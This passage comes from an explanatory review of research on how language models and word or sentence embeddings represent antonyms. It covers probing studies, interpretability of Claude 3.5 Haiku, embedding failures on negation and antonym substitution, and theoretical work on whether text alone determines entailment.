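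Removing the antonym features changed the label of 62% of the antonym pairs, while removing the synonym features changed the label of 24% of the synonym pairs. Adding the antonym features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe classed as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Equally large sets of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. The effects were much weaker in the smaller models. In GPT-2, removing features changed 13% of the labels, and adding them raised the share classed as antonyms by 3 points.

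These figures describe the probe's decisions. Diera and Scherp did not measure whether Llama itself became worse at naming or using antonyms, and they make no claim about that. Because they chose the features by the probe's weights, removing them was bound to affect the probe to some extent. The experiment does show that the probe gets much of its evidence for antonyms from a small part of the vector, less than 1% of the available features.

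### A much lower score in the same model

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* reports a very different result for Llama 3.1 8B. The study tested whether one can recognise the relation between two words from their vectors when the words occur in separate sentences, such as *day* in one and *night* in another. The researchers excluded pairs from the same sentence, because appearing together could reveal the relation. The sentences came from SemCor, a set of 352 articles from the Brown Corpus in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word.

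The probe calculated a score for each relation r from the two vectors x and y:

score(r) = xᵀ W_r y

This has the same form as the product of a query and a key, but the probe had to learn the matrix W_r from labelled pairs. It chose the relation with the highest score from seven options, including "unrelated".

The published F1 scores are "controlled", meaning that the researchers trained a second probe on random vectors and subtracted its score. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, but a probe can still learn from them how common each relation is. For words paired with a more general word, such as *dog* and *animal*, the Llama probe scored 0.49 and the random-vector probe scored 0.24, so the controlled score was 0.25.

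| | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| More general word | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

ModernBERT is a recent masked model, and LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in many hidden words over several rounds. Both scored lower on antonyms than fastText, which has only one vector per word. Llama scored about the same as fastText. Its antonym score was 0.15 both before and after subtracting the control, so the control does not explain why it was low.

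The study also counted how often the probe recognised antonyms in both orders, as *day–night* and as *night–day*. The controlled rates were 12% for fastText, 5% for Llama, 1% for ModernBERT and zero for LLaDA. Most antonym classifiers designed for static embeddings are built to treat the two orders alike, but this probe was not.

The researchers suggest that fastText did comparatively well because antonymy depends on particular words as well as on meanings, and a static vector represents only the word. To test the word's influence, they hid it from the model and kept the rest of the sentence. This lowered Llama's antonym score by 0.07 on average, but ModernBERT's by only 0.01, and it raised LLaDA's by 0.01. Disrupting attention, which kept the model from using context properly, lowered all three scores by 0.06. ModernBERT and LLaDA therefore seem to have relied on context, although their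 scores were so low that they had little room to fall.

### Why the two results differ

An accuracy of 98% and an F1 of 0.15 for the same model look contradictory, but the two studies asked for different things.

| | Diera and Scherp | *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the words occur | together in one short sentence | in separate sentences |
| Input to the probe | average of all vectors in the sentence | one vector for each word |
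| Layer | best of 32 | last |
| Antonym pairs | 1,000 | 137 pairs of senses |
| Antonyms as a share of the data | 20% | about 3.5% |
| Word classes | nouns, verbs and adjectives | nouns |
| Score | accuracy | F1 |

The most important difference seems to be whether the two words share a sentence. If they do, attention can compare them, and the probe only has to detect the result. Otherwise, the vector for *day* contains nothing computed from *night*, and the probe has to make the comparison itself. A model might work out that two words are opposites when it processes them together, without storing the relation in each word's separate vector.

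The choice of layer could also matter. A causal model uses its last layer to predict the next word, so in "The next day was", the last-layer vector for *day* has to predict *was*. Information about the meaning of *day* may be easier to find in earlier layers. Diera and Scherp found most of the evidence for relations around the middle layers.

The low proportion of antonyms lowers F1 even if the classifier is equally good. Suppose a probe recognises 60% of antonym pairs and wrongly accepts 5% of all other pairs. If antonyms make up 20% of the data, its precision is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. If they make up 3.5%, its precision falls to 0.30 and its F1 to 0.40. Its accuracy on antonyms is 60% in both cases. Imbalance can therefore explain part of the gap, though the F1 in this example is still well above 0.15.

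The number of different pairs may matter more. The 137 pairs of senses produced about 95,000 examples because words like *day* occur in many sentences, but the examples of any one pair are largely repetitive. The study divided the vocabulary into four parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other three. Both words of a pair must be on the same side of this split, so if the words were assigned at random, each round would have about 77 antonym pairs for training and nine for testing. The matrix for a single relation has almost 17 million entries in Llama (4,096 × 4,096), compared with 90,000 in fastText. With so few pairs, a probe could easily learn details of the training words that do not carry over to new ones. Smaller matrices may have helped fastText, but they do not explain the whole ranking, because ModernBERT's are also much smaller than Llama's and it scored lower.

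The results for fastText suggest that the design had a large effect. On the lexical split, ICE-NET reached an F1 of 0.79 on nouns with fastText vectors, although it only had to tell antonyms from synonyms, and labelling every pair as antonyms would have scored 0.67. Still, vectors of the same type gave only 0.16 in the other, harder test, so a low score there cannot mean that the vectors contain hardly any information about opposition.

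No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time. An informative test would keep the nouns, layer and probe the same and change only whether the two words appear in the same sentence or in separate ones. Until then, the results are evidence that a linear probe can recognise antonyms that Llama processes together (98%) and that the relation is hard to recover from two separate occurrences (0.15).

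### Naming antonyms

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) tested six models by having them complete sentences such as "a question is the opposite of an ...". The models were two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (another masked model) and Llama 3. Forty-eight crowd workers completed the same sentences. The antonym sentences used nine wordings and 91 nouns.

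People's first answer was a correct antonym 90% of the time, compared with 57% for the best model, the smaller Llama. On the other relations, the best models typically got about 30% right, while people scored between 54% and 75%. The marking was not more generous for antonyms. Each word had only 1.1 accepted answers on average for antonyms, compared with 3.0 for synonyms and 20.5 for more specific words.

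People also found antonyms easiest and agreed on them most, so part of the models' advantage on antonyms may come from the relation itself. Most nouns with an antonym have one obvious candidate, whereas someone asked for a part of a house can choose among *door*, *roof* and many others. The Llama model with 70 billion weights generally scored below the one with 8 billion on antonyms, although it was better at naming each member of a pair when given the other. It did this for 67% of antonym pairs and 34% of synonym pairs.

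The models also produced antonyms when the sentence described a different relation. After "an answer is similar to a", people wrote *response*, *reply* and *solution*, but five of the six models ranked *question* first, and the larger Llama ranked it third. The masked models favoured antonyms whatever relation the sentence described. The Llama models did so less, and mainly when the sentence described a synonym.

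Cao and colleagues call this "antonymy bias" and suspect that it comes from phrases like "day or night", in which opposites appear together. The frequency of the individual words explains the bias poorly, since its correlations with the models' scores were generally below 0.30. They also warn in their corpus study that models may be able to pass completion tests by a shortcut. A model that had learned only that *answer* often accompanies *question* could correctly complete "the opposite of a question is an ..." without representing opposition.

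Such a shortcut would be expected to produce the mistake with "similar to". But a model that used only this shortcut would give the same answer for every relation, and the Llama models changed their answers with the wording. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so the results do not show how often current assistants make this mistake. A test with opposites that rarely occur together, such as *adulterate* and *purify*, would better separate the shortcut from a more general ability.

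### The opposite of "small"

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku names an opposite. The researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its internal vectors down into features, much as Diera and Scherp did, and traced which features influenced the answer.

Their simplified account of the calculation has four steps.

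1. At the word *small*, features in the early layers represent its size.
2. At the end of the sentence, features in the middle layers represent the instruction to give an opposite.
3. Together these activate features for largeness.
4. Other features, which respond to the language of the text, determine whether the answer is *large*, *grand* or the Chinese word for "big".

Much of this was common to the three languages. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions, although only ten were influential enough to appear in all three diagrams. In a shorter summary, Anthropic describes them as shared features for smallness and oppositeness.

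To test this account, the researchers replaced one part of the calculation at a time and left the others in place. They first suppressed the antonym features and inserted features from "A synonym of 'small' is". The model then gave a synonym in the right language, even though the inserted features came from an English sentence. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, taken from the word *hot*, the model gave an antonym of *hot*. When they changed the language features, the model answered in a different language.

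The same antonym features worked for size and for temperature, so they seem to represent an operation that applies to different dimensions. These results are hard to explain if the model had only learned that *large* often follows *small*. A transformer can combine the operation with the word it applies to, which no single vector offset in a static embedding space can do.

The evidence has gaps, however. To produce a synonym, the researchers inserted the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and the answer changed only once the strength reached about four times normal. More importantly, the model gets from *small* to *large* partly by changing which words its attention heads (separate attention units in each layer) draw on, and the method cannot trace such changes. It shows that antonym features help to select *large*, but not how the model finds the right word. *Small* and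 *hot* are also very common adjectives that often appear beside their opposites, so the model could still depend on learned pairs in the part the method cannot trace.

The features for "antonym" and "synonym" have opposite effects on the answer, but their vectors did not point in opposite directions either. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the model. The dot products between the two groups' encoder vectors were all positive, and the lowest between their decoder vectors was only slightly negative. The two kinds of feature probably have much in common, since both become active when a sentence asks for a word related to a given adjective.

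### The gender contrast

A transformer can represent the difference between *man* and *woman* in the fixed vector of a word, in the changing vector of a particular occurrence, or in the vector it uses to predict the next word. The prediction vector is the easiest to relate to the gender direction in static embeddings. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a definition by Park and colleagues, who say that a model represents gender linearly if every matched pair of output vectors differs in the same direction g:

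e_queen − e_king = α · g, with α > 0

The length α can vary from pair to pair. Substituting this into the equation for two competing words gives

log [ P(queen | X) / P(king | X) ] = α · g · h(X)

A single number, g · h(X), would then shift the odds of *queen* against *king*, *woman* against *man* and *actress* against *actor* in the same direction. After the words "her crown", the model could raise this number and make each female word more likely than its male counterpart.

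The quality of the direction depends on the word pairs that researchers use to find it. *King* and *queen* differ in gender, but according to the same framework paper, they also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring cards in a deck. Researchers cannot tell from one pair which of these differences a direction represents, but they can from several, because *man* and *woman*, for example, are not playing cards. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs for static embeddings for much the same reason.

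Training leaves the cosines between output vectors partly undetermined, so Park and colleagues also had to choose how to measure angles. They chose a measure that puts contrasts at right angles if they can vary independently. Gender and language can, for example, because a word for a male or female person can be either English or French. The angle between two directions then reflects how the concepts are related, and depends less on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

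Later work generally accepts that language models have a gender direction, but does not treat this as a rule for all concepts. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes male and female as an established case that relies on matched word pairs, and notes that researchers have since extended the approach to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that whether such directions appear depends on the model, the test data and the feature.

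*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) looked for a gender direction in a Dutch BERT model's contextual embeddings, which represent words as they appear in actual sentences. The researchers collected embeddings of words with an unambiguous gender and trained a linear classifier to separate the male words from the female ones. No word appeared in both the training set and the test set. The classifier's weights define the gender direction, and the position of any other embedding along that direction is its gender score. The researchers repeated the procedure at successive stages of BERT's training to track how well a linear boundary separated the two groups.

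Contextual embeddings let researchers test whether a sentence changes a word's gender score. In "The nurse said she was tired", *she* indicates that the nurse is a woman. A masked model can use attention to add that information to the vector of *nurse*, but a causal model cannot, because *she* comes later. A masked model may still fail to do so, as in the cases that the Dutch study's subtitle, *When BERT Ignores Explicit Gender Cues*, refers to. The vectors of *man* and *woman* can therefore differ along a clear gender direction while the vector of *nurse* hardly changes with the pronoun.

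## When the closeness of opposites causes errors

Placing *hot* near *cold* is a mistake when a task requires words with the same meaning, such as compiling a thesaurus, but not when it requires related words, such as sorting articles by topic.

### Relatedness and similarity

*SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) separates similarity from relatedness, which earlier tests of word vectors had mixed together. *Car* and *bike* are similar because both have wheels and serve as transport, while *car* and *petrol* are only related, because they often occur together. Opposites such as *hot* and *cold* are hard to classify this way because they are clearly related and share most of their meaning, yet few people would call them similar.

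WordSim-353, an older list of rated word pairs, instructed its raters to count antonyms as similar because they belong to the same domain or describe features of the same concept. The instructions for SimLex-999 do not mention antonyms. They introduce similarity through synonyms such as *cup* and *mug*, warn that related words like *car* and *tyre* are not similar, and ask raters who are unsure to consider how close the two words are to being synonyms.

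Opposites score low by that standard. On a scale from 0 to 10, the raters gave 0.60 to *smart* and *dumb* and 0.23 to *shrink* and *grow*. They gave 0.30 to *dirty* and *narrow*, which are almost unrelated. Since the raters put opposites at the bottom of the scale along with unrelated words, their ratings can't measure how much meaning two words share.

*SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) applied the same guidelines to 3,500 verb pairs and did tell raters to give antonyms low scores. *Stay* and *leave* received 0.17. The two sets of ratings correlate at 0.91 for the 170 pairs that appear in both lists. The explicit instruction may therefore have made little difference, although most of those pairs are probably not opposites.

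Opposites considerably lower the scores of word vectors on such tests. About a tenth of the pairs in SimVerb are antonyms or near-antonyms, and leaving them out raises the correlation between the human ratings and the cosines of ConceptNet's vectors from 0.57 to 0.68. This may be because seeing *stay* beside *leave* draws a rater's attention to the one respect in which they differ, while the cosine gives every coordinate its usual weight. If so, the low correlation is partly a fault of the test. In support of this explanation, people who rate opposites one feature at a time find them almost as similar as synonyms. But giving a transformer both words together did not bring its cosines into line with the ratings, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

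### Antonyms in a Turkish synonym graph

The closeness of opposites is a problem for a list of synonyms, whatever the explanation for it. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of Turkish synonyms built from 15 million terms, many of them legal or technical. A search program can use such a network to find documents that use a different word for the same thing. If the network linked *guilty* to *innocent*, the program would return the wrong documents.

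The antonyms entered at the first step. Tosun and colleagues trained a transformer to convert each term into a vector, found the 100 nearest neighbours of every term and kept the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.70. This cut-off removed little, leaving about 1.3 billion of a possible 1.5 billion pairs. They set it low to avoid losing synonyms, but they warn that even a cut-off of 0.85 often admits antonyms. A stricter cut-off removes distant synonyms along with distant antonyms but keeps the closest antonyms.

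Turkish lacked the antonym lists that counter-fitting needs, so Tosun and colleagues instead trained a second transformer to read two terms together and label them as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms (words of the same kind). The training pairs came from *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, and Gemini generated most of them. Because 72% of the pairs were co-hyponyms, the team gave more weight to errors on the rarer labels. With their formula, a mistake on an antonym counts about seven times as much as one on a co-hyponym.

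A pair stayed in the network only if the classifier labelled it as synonyms with confidence above 0.70. The program also dropped any pair that the classifier labelled as synonyms in one order and antonyms in the other. These filters reduced the 1.3 billion pairs to 520 million. The table shows how the classifier performed on labelled pairs.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
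| Antonyms | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Co-hyponyms | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The classifier recognised 93% of the antonyms. It was weakest on synonyms, the label that mattered most, and about a quarter of the pairs it called synonyms were something else. Most of these were probably co-hyponyms, which are far more common in the data than antonyms and harder to tell from synonyms.

However, the figures cannot all be exact, because precision is below recall for all three labels. That would mean the classifier assigned each label more often than it occurs in the test data, which is impossible if every pair receives exactly one label. The scores also mainly measure agreement with Gemini, and the candidate pairs probably contain a different mix of relations from the test data.

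A program that groups synonyms follows links from word to word, so one false link can cause more than one wrong entry. Tosun and colleagues give the example of a chain from *sıcak* ("hot") through *acı*, which means both "spicy" and "pain", to *depresyon* ("depression"). To prevent this, they let a term join an existing group only if it is linked to more than 51% of the members. If *cold* has a false link to *hot* but none to *scorching* or *boiling*, it is linked to only one of the group's three members and stays out.

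The rule doesn't help when neither word in a false pair belongs to a group yet, because the pair then starts a new one. At least half of the 2.9 million finished groups have three members or fewer, so there are often too few members to form a majority against a wrong link. Tosun and colleagues say their method produces graphs free of antonyms, but they did not count the antonyms that remained.

### How sentence-embedding models learn what is similar

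Search programs usually compare whole texts rather than single words. They use sentence-embedding models, which convert a sentence or passage into one vector. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that the kind of similarity such a model learns depends entirely on its training. Developers usually start with a pretrained transformer and train it further on matching texts, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase. For a text q and its match p, training reduces

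loss = −log [ e^(cos(q, p)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(q, t)/τ) ]

The sum covers the match and some non-matching texts t, usually the matches of other texts in the same batch. The constant τ, called the temperature, determines how strongly the closest texts dominate the sum. Tosun and colleagues set it to 0.07.

Suppose q is "The drug raises blood pressure". The cosines in this table are invented. The last column shows each text's term in the sum relative to the match's term.

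| Text | Cosine with q | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| This medicine increases blood pressure (match) | 0.80 | 1 |
| The train leaves at nine | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| The drug lowers blood pressure | 0.90 | 4.2 |

If the batch contains the match and 127 texts like the one about the train, the match accounts for 99.4% of the sum and the loss is only 0.006. Training therefore changes the model very little, even though the model places the contradictory sentence closer to q than it places the paraphrase. If the contradictory sentence is among the non-matching texts, the match's share falls to 19% and the loss rises to 1.6. Training then moves "raises" and "lowers" apart.

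Developers call such texts hard negatives. A random batch rarely contains two sentences that contradict each other, so developers have to collect or generate hard negatives. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training on sets of three texts that a large language model generated for this purpose.

Developers may have good reason to limit training that moves contradictory sentences far apart. Someone who asks whether a drug raises blood pressure needs to find the article reporting that the drug lowers it, and a model trained this way could miss that article.

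### Tests with negation

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), Hongliu Cao tested eight recent models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original was closer to its negation or to the second sentence. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, which are nearly paraphrases, it was closer in about 23%. In one example, a model gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation.

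The effect is stronger in long sentences, where one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence of more than 40 words from a text about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

In SemAntoNeg, a test from 2022, the model has to choose the paraphrase of a sentence from three candidates that contain negations and antonyms. To do so, it has to treat a word as equivalent to its antonym with *not* added. This equivalence strictly holds only for complementary opposites such as *dead* and *alive*.

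Guessing would score 33% on SemAntoNeg. Cao found that two older models scored 31% and 35%, while eight recent ones averaged 59%. Of three larger models built on language models, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 82% and the other two scored 55% and 59%, so size alone did not produce the improvement.

### Tests with antonym substitution

Tests that replace a word with its antonym are rarer, partly because many sentences contain no suitable word. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) considered adding antonyms to its negation test but left them out because they would have affected too few of its sentences.

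Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Sentence Smith* by generating test sentences from large collections of paraphrases. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph and turns the result back into a sentence. For antonyms, it takes the replacement word from WordNet. The program keeps only the altered sentences that a separate classifier labels, with over 90% confidence, as contradicting the original. The table shows how often, across 29 embedding models, the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase.

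| Change | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Roles swapped, as in "the tiger bites the snake" | 21% |
| Detail removed | 10% |
| More general word, such as *animal* for *snake* | 9% |

Antonyms misled the models about as often as negation did. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to more than 275 languages. Its test gives a model a non-English sentence, its English translation and an altered version of that translation. The model should place the correct translation closer to the original sentence than the altered one. In this test, however, negation was consistently the easiest change to detect. Antonyms, swapped roles and more general words were harder, and none of these three was consistently the hardest.

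Averaged over the four changes, LaBSE, a model for matching translations, chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has more than ten times as many weights, scored 80%. Michail and colleagues note that LaBSE's training included hard negatives, which may have helped, but the task also closely resembles what LaBSE was built to do. LaBSE ranked only 16th of 29 on Li and colleagues' English paraphrases. Accuracy fell by about 16% when the test used paragraphs instead of single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

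### How much is due to shared words

Two sentences with opposite meanings are close partly because they contain mostly the same words. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, that each word vector has length 1 and that different words in the same sentence are at right angles. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "The drug lowers blood pressure" share four of their five words. If c is the cosine of *raises* and *lowers*, and each is also at right angles to the four shared words, the cosine of the sentences is

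(4 + c) / 5

With c = 0.7, the result is 0.94. It would be 0.80 if *raises* and *lowers* were as unrelated as *raises* and *Tuesday*, and 0.60 even if their vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions. Transformers combine words in more complicated ways, but the calculation suggests that separating opposite words would not be enough to separate the sentences that contain them.

Many tests are distorted because a paraphrase often uses different words from the original sentence, while a contradictory sentence shares more of them. Frias (2026) measured this distortion in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. In one test pair, an instruction to "withhold the study drug" and an instruction to administer it had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

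Frias wrote versions of 20 sentences that either kept the original meaning or reversed it, some sharing many words with the original and others few. Frias then measured the probability that a faithful version had a higher cosine similarity to the original than a reversed one, where guessing would give 0.5. When the reversed versions shared about 72% of their words with the original and the faithful ones only 6%, the probability was at most 0.04 for all nine model configurations. By this comparison, the models seem to treat opposite meanings as more similar than matching ones.

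When both versions shared about the same number of words with the original, the probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, depending on the model and the task. The two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90 when both versions had high overlap. Some models' vectors therefore distinguish a reversed instruction from a faithful one, but a difference in wording can easily outweigh this difference in meaning. The test used only ten original sentences for each of two tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

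Li and colleagues' results support this. In one of their two collections, the true paraphrases had an average word overlap of 0.9 with the originals, and LaBSE's overall score was 0.97. In the other, the average overlap was 0.4 and the score was 0.54. Real texts are more like the second collection, since people who agree rarely use the same words, while a correction to an instruction may change only one word.

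### Adjusting the comparison

Programs often treat two texts as equivalent if their cosine exceeds a fixed limit. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) shows that such limits do not carry over between models. On the same sentence pairs, a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.76 with one model and 0.19 with another. The paper proposes converting each model's cosines to the human scale with an increasing function. This makes the limits comparable, but it keeps the pairs in the same order, so a contradiction that a model places closer than a paraphrase still scores higher after the conversion.

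Giving some coordinates more weight than others can change which sentence is closer. Cao took sentences with a paraphrase and a contradictory version and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to making the paraphrase closer. Cao then gave the coordinates that contributed most more weight in the cosine. With 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, the average accuracy of the eight recent models on the remaining examples rose from 59% to 74%, and that of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct from 82% to 87%.

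The method leaves the model unchanged, so the original vectors must already have contained the information that separates these sentences. The labelled examples were needed to identify which coordinates matter, just as something besides the vectors was needed to pick out the *oven* and *ice* columns in the invented table of counts.

The choice of examples makes a large difference. When Cao learned the weights from sentences with simple negation instead, the average score on SemAntoNeg rose by only about two points. The coordinates that register the word *not* apparently differ from those needed to combine it with an antonym.

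## Whether text alone can teach opposition

A program can find signs of opposition in vectors trained on text, but it often needs labelled examples to do so. It is then unclear how much came from the text and how much from the labels. Four questions are easy to confuse here:

- Does the closeness of two vectors show that their words are opposites?
- Can a program learn from labelled examples to recognise opposites by their vectors?
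- Does a large enough body of text determine which words are opposites?
- Does text determine which end of a scale each word names in the world, for example that people call fire *hot* and not *cold* because of how it feels?

Closeness does not show that two words are opposites, since synonyms and other related words are close too. Labelled examples help, and one classifier trained on them was right about four times in five on pairs of unfamiliar adjectives. But its accuracy does not establish what text alone can teach, because a classifier can miss information in the text or get information from its labels that the text lacks. Text alone may well be enough to learn which words are opposites, but not which end of the scale each one names.

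### Different words and opposite words

Harris claimed in 1951 that words with different meanings always differ somewhere in distribution. If so, enough text will separate *hot* from *cold*, but it will also separate *hot* from *scorching*, so a difference in distribution does not by itself show that two words are opposites. Harris's 1954 paper contains a more useful idea, in a passage that *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* quotes. If the environments of two words are "always different in some regular way", a linguist can define a relation between the words by that type of difference. However, Harris did not work out which types of difference match which relations in meaning, except for synonymy.

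Sahlgren's distinction between shared neighbours and direct co-occurrence partly explains how opposites could be identified from text alone. Synonyms, opposites and words of the same kind, such as *Monday* and *Tuesday*, can all replace each other, so they share neighbours and fall into one class. Direct co-occurrence then helps pick out the opposites within that class, at least for pairs that people often mention together.

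Finding how two similar words differ is harder still. Paperno describes a 2018 competition in which programs had to decide whether an attribute distinguishes one word from another, as *red* distinguishes *apple* from *banana*. The best program was right 75% of the time and a method based on cosine similarity 61%, with an estimated ceiling of 90%. These programs are old, and their errors don't necessarily mean the text lacked the information. Paperno concludes from the game in which people guess a missing word that distribution captures more than 80% of contrasts between words, and that the rest require knowledge of what the words refer to. The pairs Paperno lists as indistinguishable, such as *baseball* and *basketball*, are words of the same kind, and none are opposites.

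### Opposition as a pattern of entailment

Opposites also differ from other words in what the sentences containing them entail. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "The soup is hot" entails "The soup is not cold", but not the reverse, because the soup may be lukewarm.

This pattern alone does not identify opposites, since "The car is red" entails "The car is not green" in the same way. But in comparisons, "The soup is hotter than the tea" entails "The tea is colder than the soup", whereas one car can be redder than another without the second being greener than the first. A learner that knew every entailment between sentences could therefore tell many opposites from words that merely exclude each other.

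Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, showed how the probabilities of sentences could reveal entailments. In their simplest case, a speaker chooses at random among the sentences that he or she believes to be true. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly if

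p(xy) = p(xx)

In other words, after saying x, the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x.

For example, suppose some soup is hot, lukewarm or cold, each with a probability of 1/3. The speaker can call it "hot", "cold", "not hot" or "not cold", or stop talking. Exactly two of the four descriptions are true in each case, and stopping is always allowed, so each permitted choice has a probability of 1/3. Any given two descriptions in a row then have a probability of 1/9 in every case where both are true.

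| First (x) | Second (y) | p(xy) | p(xx) | Does x entail y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | not cold | 1/27 | 1/27 | yes |
| not cold | hot | 1/27 | 2/27 | no |
| hot | cold | 0 | 1/27 | no |

The test gives the right answer in all three rows. It also distinguishes the kinds of opposites, since "not dead" entails "alive" but "not cold" does not entail "hot", because the soup could be lukewarm.

### Speakers who avoid redundancy

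Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random. Someone who has just called the soup hot has little reason to add that it isn't cold. Merrill and colleagues therefore built a second model on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative and economical. In this model, the probability of adding y after x in a given situation is proportional to

exp(α · information added by y − cost of y)

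The cost can be the length of the sentence, and α determines how much the speaker cares about being informative. If $ marks the end of a text, the test for entailment becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The right-hand side compares repeating y with stopping. Repetition adds no information, so this ratio depends only on the effort of saying y. The left-hand side makes the same comparison after x. If x is "The soup is hot" and y is "The soup is not cold", y adds nothing to x, so the two ratios are equal. If the two sentences are swapped, y tells the listener something new whenever it is true, and a truthful speaker would not say it if the soup were lukewarm. The ratios then generally differ.

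Merrill and colleagues later found that the two ratios can also be equal for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other, so the test could mistake a contradiction for an entailment. "The soup is hot. The soup is cold." is such a pair if the soup might have cooled in between. A plausible reason is that y would be very informative in the few situations where both sentences are true, which can offset the many situations where nobody would say it.

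The test also needs a great deal of text if a program estimates the probabilities by counting. For four-word sentences, Merrill and colleagues estimate about ten billion training sentences, roughly the size of the collection used for the language model GPT-3. In their formula, each additional word multiplies the requirement by 21. Comparing "The soup is hot" with "The soup is not cold" would need about a hundred billion sentences, because the second sentence has five words. Ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷.

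A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, so it should need less text than counting does. In a simulated language with only three possible situations, a model that predicted each sentence from the previous two separated entailments from other pairs better than counting did. But the test depends on p(yy), the probability of saying the same thing twice. People seldom do this, so ordinary training does little to make a model's estimate of that probability accurate.

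Merrill and colleagues also proved a more general result, which does not assume Grice's kind of speaker. Two interpretations of a language may disagree about which sentences stand in a given relation in meaning. If every such pair gives at least one text a different probability, then the probabilities of texts determine that relation.

Opposition very probably meets this condition. If English speakers used *hot* and *cold* as synonyms, they would hardly ask whether the water was hot or cold, or write that the soup was hot when it should have been cold. This is the best argument that text determines which words are opposites. However, the proof shows that a rule for reading the relation from the probabilities exists without giving the rule, and Merrill and colleagues note that a computer might be unable to calculate it.

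### The entailment test on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to several families of language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They used four large sets of sentence pairs that people had labelled, and calculated the logarithm of the first ratio minus that of the second:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

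According to the theory, the score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it does not. On all four sets, the score separated the pairs better than chance, but entailments scored higher, the reverse of what was expected. Models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better. Merrill and colleagues followed one model through training, and its separation improved sharply after about a billion words and word pieces.

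Their explanation is that people repeat themselves far more than the theory allows. In sources including Wikipedia, news reports and restaurant reviews, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences follow from the five sentences before them, depending on the source. By a conservative estimate, the figure would be at most about 0.005% (one in 22,000) if speakers avoided redundancy.

Of these redundant sentences, 44% repeated an earlier statement and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained that a beer contained a lemon and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." The addition tells the reader almost nothing new, but it names the alternative the writer is rejecting. People write "hot, not cold" for the same reason, so the redundancy that disrupts the test may also be evidence of which words contrast.

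The original direction worked better for sentences that differed in *and* or *or*, so no single rule fits every construction. None of the sets was designed to test opposites, and the main analysis grouped contradictions with unrelated sentences. The study is good evidence that models trained to predict words pick up some entailments. But it took human labels to tell which end of the score meant entailment. A program without them would have followed the theory and gotten most of the results backwards.

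### Limits on what a learner can recover

A year before the entailment theorem, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) reached a more pessimistic result in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagined a learner that can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The idea comes from programming, where code can assert that two expressions are equal, and programmers mostly write assertions they expect to be true.

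The learner succeeds if each expression's value is the same in every context, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+2", it checks all possible strings in a fixed order and keeps the first one equal to "2+2". Every other expression with the value 4 gets the same string, so equal expressions have the same representation.

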